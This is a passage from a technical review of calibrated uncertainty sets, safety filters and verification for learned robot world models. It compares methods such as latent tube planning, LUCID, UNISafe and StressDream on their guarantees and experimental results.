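Some failure detectors rely on this kind of surprise and calibrate only on successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and a 5% false-alarm target, so the alarm threshold is the highest score among those runs. As in Ward and colleagues' work, this calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures.

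### Calibrated but uninformative predictions

The main objection to calibrated probabilities is that they can be useless. Like the probe in the earlier example, a predictor that always reports a car's average 80% chance of staying on the track is calibrated, but it gives the same answer on a straight road and at the edge of a bend.

The usual reply is to judge a forecast by how well it separates cases as well as by its calibration. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives a formula that combines the two. For an outcome $Y$ of 0 or 1 and a forecast $f$,

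$$\mathbb{E}(Y-f)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big(f - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f]\big)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the expected Brier score. On the right, the first term is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can change. The second, sharpness, measures how much the true rate of safety differs between forecasts. The third is the calibration error.

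The constant 80% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose another predictor separates the situations into two equal groups, one always safe and the other safe 60% of the time, but reports probabilities of 95% and 55%. Its calibration error is 0.05 in the usual measure, while the constant forecast's is zero. Yet its Brier score is better, at $0.16 - 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.1225$.

Ranking predictors by calibration error alone can therefore favour the wrong one. In the Donkey Car follow-up, about 52.5% of normal cases were safe, so a constant forecast of 52.5% would have a calibration error near zero. The adjusted predictor's error on normal test data was 0.121, although the underlying predictor separated safe and unsafe cases well. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives an example in which a slightly miscalibrated rain forecast is at least as useful for every decision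 as a perfectly calibrated constant one. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that expected calibration error can be lower for a constant forecast than for one that reports the true probabilities.

A system can also satisfy a guarantee on misses by always warning, so Luo and colleagues report false alarms too. Iqbal and Kumar use a guarantee that limits how often a robot chooses an infeasible route, averaged over all missions. A robot that declines every mission satisfies this guarantee, so they compare how many missions each method accepts at the same risk limit.

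Mao and colleagues report Brier scores, but some are hard to reconcile with their other results. For one recurrent predictor on the racing car at 60 steps, calibration reduced the score from 0.197 to 0.002. The calibration error was 0.12 before calibration, and by the formula, removing it should lower the Brier score by at most about 0.12, unless errors in opposite directions had cancelled out within the bins. A score of 0.002 would also mean that at most 0.8% of the calibrated forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, since each of those adds at least 0.25 before averaging. Yet the same predictor's safe-or-unsafe labels missed 27% of unsafe situations.

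## Planning, filtering and verification with these sets

A planner can use an uncertainty set to search for actions that stay safe under every outcome in the set. A safety filter can override a robot's action if any of those outcomes is dangerous, and a verifier can test a finished controller against all of them.

Each of these uses can make a robot safer even when the set contains the true outcome less often than its stated probability, because almost any margin keeps the robot further from danger. Testing that probability therefore requires counting how often the true outcome falls inside the set while the controller is choosing the actions, rather than counting accidents.

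### Proofs over a generator's inputs

Verification software can prove that a neural network's output stays within limits for every input in some region, but this becomes very hard when the input is a camera image with thousands of numbers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gets around the problem by replacing the camera with a generator $G$. The generator takes an aircraft's state $s$, such as its distance from the runway's centre line and its heading, along with a few latent numbers $\ell$ that account for other variation in the image. Joining it to the controller $\pi$ gives a single network with only a handful of inputs:

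$$u = \pi\big(G(s, \ell)\big) .$$

A verifier can bound the steering command $u$ for every state in a small region and every $\ell$ in a chosen range. The equations of motion then give all the states that could follow. In the paper's example, this proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway if it starts anywhere in a large region of states.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a shadow across the centre line, the controller could still steer off the runway when one appears. The paper measures this gap with a recall score and uses that score to compare two generators.

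Conformal prediction could turn this measurement into a guarantee. An engineer would take held-out camera images with known states, measure how far each is from the closest image the generator can produce for that state, and calibrate a radius $r$ from those distances. The verifier would then have to allow for any change of size up to $r$ to the generated images, as well as for every $\ell$. The paper leaves combining these two kinds of variation to future work. If $r$ is as large as the radii of the balls around generated samples in the earlier examples, the proof may well fail.

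*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes a generator joined to the controller as the state of the art, and notes that no established method models the full range of real images a system might encounter. The approach also needs a known state and known equations of motion, while a latent world model has to learn both.

### From error ellipsoids to tubes

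Nath and colleagues plan entirely in a learned latent space. Their planner chooses a sequence of latent states $\zeta_k$ and actions $v_k$, then works out how far the real latent states could stray from it. To do this, it linearises the learned predictor around the plan:

$$d_{k+1} = A_k d_k + B_k c_k + E_k w_k, \qquad \|w_k\| \le 1 .$$

Here $d_k$ is the deviation from the planned latent state, and $c_k$ is a correction to the planned action. $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the predictor's derivatives, and $E_k$ stretches the unit ball into the calibrated error ellipsoid.

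A technique called system level synthesis chooses the plan together with a rule for correcting it as new images arrive. It optimises matrices $\Phi_{k,j}$, which describe how much an error at step $j$ still affects the latent state at step $k$. The states that the robot could reach at step $k$ form one slice of a tube:

$$\mathcal R_k = \zeta_k \oplus \Phi_{k,0}\mathcal B \oplus \dots \oplus \Phi_{k,k-1}\mathcal B ,$$

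where $\mathcal B$ is the unit ball and $\oplus$ adds every member of one set to every member of the other.

Suppose the latent state is a single number, deviations grow by 10% per step, and each step adds an error of up to 0.5. Without corrections, the deviation after five steps can reach

$$0.5\,(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + 1.1^3 + 1.1^4) \approx 3.05 .$$

If the controller subtracts 0.6 times the observed deviation at each step, the old deviation halves instead of growing, and the bound falls to 0.97. The corrections can reach 0.56, so the plan has to leave that much of the motor's range unused.

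The whole tube must also pass the failure classifier. If the classifier's score changes by 2 per unit of latent distance and the tube extends 0.97 to either side, the planned state must score at least 1.94 above the calibrated threshold. The planner also keeps the tube inside the calibrated region of familiar latent states.

### What the tube theorem assumes

Nath and colleagues prove that all the latent states and actions of a plan stay inside their tubes with probability at least $1-\delta$. By the union bound described earlier, every one-step error lies in its calibrated ellipsoid with that probability. The tubes contain every trajectory that such errors can produce, provided that three assumptions hold:

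- The error scores that occur while the planner controls the robot are exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- At each step, the error ellipsoid for the state and action that really occur fits inside the one the planner used.
- The tubes are correct for the linearised dynamics.

Exchangeability is especially doubtful in the cube task, where the gripper has to stay below 9 cm. Without this constraint, the planner exceeded 9 cm in every trial, because the model's training biased the arm toward lifting the cube. Plans that obey the constraint therefore probably use movements that are uncommon in the expert recordings used to set the error bounds.

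The ellipsoid condition holds automatically for the cube and the rope, because those tasks use the same ellipsoid everywhere. In Reacher, the simulated arm task, the ellipsoid depends on the state and action, and the planner computes it from the planned states and actions. If the arm drifts to a state where errors are larger, the condition can fail, and the optimisation includes nothing to prevent this.

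The linearisation leaves a gap in the proof. The predictor is a nonlinear network, so it differs from its linear approximation by some remainder. The calibrated ellipsoid bounds only the difference between the network and reality, and the proof extends its result from the linear system to the real one without bounding the remainder. In the one-number example, a remainder of $0.1\,d^2$ would reach about 0.09 at the edge of the tube, nearly a fifth of the allowed error. An engineer could enlarge the ellipsoids to include a bound on the remainder, but this would widen the tubes.

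To save time, the solver also runs only one round of optimisation per control step instead of continuing until it converges, so a plan may not satisfy every constraint exactly. Even with perfect tubes, physical safety would depend on how often the failure classifier misses failures.

### Safety with and without tubes

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with 35 random starts and goals per task. The rope had to clear an obstacle, and the arm had to avoid a range of joint angles. The table gives the share of trials without a violation.

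| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tubes | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Without tubes, restricted to familiar states | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Without tubes or that restriction | 100% | 25.0% | 77.8% |
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |
| Existing latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.1% |

The versions without tubes use the same calibrated classifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of the tubes. The tubes made no difference to safety in Reacher but a very large difference for the cube. For the rope, the better version without tubes had eight violations in what appear to be 36 trials, while the version with tubes had none. If the tubes had no effect, the probability that all eight violations would occur in the version without them would be about 0.3%.

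These are small samples for judging a failure rate. If the true rate were 8.2%, 35 trials without a failure would still occur 5% of the time, since $0.918^{35} \approx 0.05$. By the same standard, the two violations in 35 trials for the cube are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%.

The results also don't test whether the tubes contain the latent states as often as the theorem guarantees. For the rope, the guaranteed coverage was at most 60% per plan, but all 35 trials were safe. A latent state can leave its tube without the rope touching the obstacle, and the tubes may have been wider than necessary. Nath and colleagues show example rollouts that stay inside their tubes, but a direct test would count how often the encoded states left the tubes over many plans.

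The planner with tubes has not yet controlled a real robot. In the hardware experiments, two arms moved a rope using the version without tubes or safety constraints. Computing time could be an obstacle. On a fast graphics card, each step with tubes took about 0.36 seconds on the cube task and 0.65 seconds on the rope task. The simulated recordings for those tasks run at 20 steps per second, which would leave 0.05 seconds per step.

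### A game against the worst plausible dynamics

LUCID, the method of Seo and Bajcsy, searches its calibrated set for the dynamics that would be worst for the robot. Its safety filter uses a value function that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ \ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \min_{f \in \mathcal F(z,a)} \mathbb E_{z' \sim f}\big[V(z')\big] \Big\} .$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the failure classifier's score, which is zero or negative for a failure, and $\mathcal F(z,a)$ is the uncertainty set for latent state $z$ and action $a$. $V(z)$ is the lowest score the robot can expect if it acts as well as possible and the dynamics are as unfavorable as the set allows. When a proposed action has a value of zero or less, the filter replaces it.

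The car whose steering is sometimes reversed shows why the worst case matters. Let $a$ be the steering command and $g$ the rate at which safety changes with the car's heading. Steering changes safety by about $ga$ if the command works normally and by $-ga$ if it is reversed. The worst case is $-|ga|$, so the best choice near an obstacle is to drive straight ($a = 0$). If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average change is zero for every $a$, so averaging gives no reason to prefer driving straight.

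Computing an exact solution is infeasible in a latent space with about a thousand dimensions, so three networks train against each other inside the world model. A critic estimates $V$, a safety policy chooses actions that raise it, and a disturbance network alters the model's predictions to lower it. The disturbance network is penalized for leaving the set.

Seo and Bajcsy prove that the exact solution never overestimates safety if the true dynamics lie in the set for every state and action, because a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value for any one member. Conformal calibration does not establish this condition, because its guarantee holds only on average and only for the encoded outcome. The learned solution can also overestimate safety, because its estimated value is too high if the disturbance network fails to find the worst case.

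In the earlier comparison with an exact solution for the simulated car, LUCID labelled a few per cent of unsafe states as safe. The theorem would rule out such errors if its conditions held exactly and the classifier were perfect. Seo and Bajcsy also applied several filters to 1,000 action sequences, half of which would have led to failure under the worst disturbance.

| How the filter treats uncertainty | Failures, reversed steering | Failures, drift |
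|---|---|---|
| Averages over the model's predictions | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Uses the worst of ten samples | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Averages over the worst 5% of outcomes | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| Searches the calibrated set (LUCID) | 3.8% | 2.1% |

This is good evidence that searching the set leads to safer decisions than sampling from the model. Both disturbances were in the 4,000 training trajectories, so the world model had been trained on the outcomes the search needed to find.

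### Fewer failures, but more unfinished tasks

A filter can avoid failures by preventing the robot from finishing its task, so judging a filter requires both its failure rate and its completion rate. Seo and Bajcsy simulated a robot arm that tilts one block to slide a second block onto a third, with randomly varied mass, friction and bounciness. Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure, on an arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives results for learned policies under different filters.

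| Task | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding a block | none | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| | average over predictions | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| | LUCID without the in-domain test | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| | LUCID | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| Pulling out a block | none | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | no uncertainty estimate | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | UNISafe using variance of the ensemble's means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
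| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

LUCID and UNISafe both reduced failures and increased successes. Using the variance of the ensemble's means gave slightly fewer failures than standard UNISafe, but the robot left far more tasks unfinished.

LUCID's benefit was less clear when Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings. With LUCID, 77 of the demonstrations avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 10 without a filter. But the filter mostly turned failures into unfinished runs, which rose from 20% to 55% of all runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 33% to 34%.

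Robustness also helped when the physics was fixed, so that the only errors came from the model and its limited view of the scene. One learned policy failed 56% of the time without a filter, 39% with the average-based filter and 18% with LUCID.

The fall in failures from 44% to 13% mentioned earlier came from safety filtering on a real robot serving a fried egg. Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by covering the spatula with different tapes, and replayed 50 recorded trajectories on three surfaces.

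LUCID also steered a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. This network generated eight sequences of 16 actions, and the world model predicted a pessimistic future for each. The robot then carried out the sequence with the best predicted result. Over 20 trials per method, successes rose from 7 (35%) to 14 (70%), while choosing by ordinary predictions gave no improvement. If steering with LUCID had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

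Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe in the real world on Jenga, using a world model trained on 720 trajectories, only 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter without an uncertainty estimate.

None of these results measures whether the calibrated probabilities held. UNISafe's guarantee limits how often familiar transitions exceed the disagreement threshold, so a lower failure rate does not test it. Seo and colleagues say the guarantee applies to one component, not to the whole filter. Testing LUCID's calibrated probability would require counting how often the encoded outcomes stayed in the KL ball while the filter was choosing actions. Seo and Bajcsy warn that coverage may weaken as the worst-case search moves away from the calibration data.

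### Searching a video model for bad outcomes

LUCID needs a model that outputs an explicit probability distribution, which diffusion-based video models do not provide. *StressDream* (2026) is an alternative for these models. A user describes a bad outcome in words, and the method adjusts the generator's starting noise to steer the video towards that outcome while keeping the planned actions the same.

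The experiments use two existing models. Vista predicts 25 frames from the front camera of a car and takes 921,600 noise values as input. Ctrl-World predicts five frames from three cameras around a robot arm and takes 57,600. For driving, the search runs for 20 optimisation steps, guided by a vision-language model and a network that matches videos to text.

The search can find rare events that ordinary sampling would miss. If a model generates an accident in one video out of a thousand, an engineer would need about 3,000 random videos for a 95% chance of seeing one. But a successful search does not show how rare the event is, because it could return a similar video whether the model gave the accident a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. The search region also has no calibrated boundary, so it has no coverage guarantee.

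When the user asked for sweets to spill from a closed bag, or for sticky sweets to spill, the search produced no spill, which suggests that it does not simply force the requested event into the video. However, a search would also miss a real accident that the model had never learned to generate. The driving model had additional training on data that included collisions, and without such data the search might have found none. Proofs over a generator's inputs have the same limitation.

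### Measuring how much a filter refuses

A calibrated filter can meet its limit on missed hazards and still refuse many safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, estimate how much of this unnecessary refusal comes from the latent space. They group recorded latent states and actions into cells of similar cases and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazard.

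Suppose cell A contains 60 safe cases and no hazards, B contains 30 safe cases and one hazard, and C contains 10 safe cases and four hazards. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe cases share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in B and C to catch all five hazards, so it refuses at least 40% of the safe cases. Allowing B would reduce that minimum to 10%, but the filter would miss one of the five hazards.

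The test uses a simulated ball in a maze. A randomly placed block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. Each action consists of five pushes, and the ball brakes if the filter refuses the action. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

Mootz and colleagues compared three latent spaces. The first came from a world model trained without safety labels, the second from a world model that was also trained to predict those labels, and the third from a small separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated a classifier on each space, with a target miss rate of 2%.

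| Latent space | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without labels | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards in recordings held out from training and calibration. The two rates slightly above 2% are within sampling error. Unlike the robot results above, these results directly support the stated probability.

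The filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, more than seven times the target. This high rate doesn't show in the average because the block caused only a small share of all hazards. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, the action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other, but this filter always made the same decision for both. The filter on the separate encoder decided correctly for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

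With the separate encoder, the planner also reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. The more restrictive filters reduced collisions further, to 4% and 1%, but stopped the ball before it reached most of its goals. The comparison is not entirely even, because in these planning runs the separate encoder used the classifier it had trained with.

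Overlap only roughly predicts how a real filter will behave. Doubling the number of latent cells lowered the ordinary world model's overlap from about 97% to 85%, but its trained classifier refused only 30% of safe actions because it could distinguish cases within a cell. Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use the information it receives. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the exact positions of the ball and block, more than when given the separate encoder's latent states.

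The 2% limit applies to hazards among random actions like those in the calibration recordings. A planner proposes actions that lead towards a goal, and hazards among these may be harder to recognise. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to planned actions for future work.
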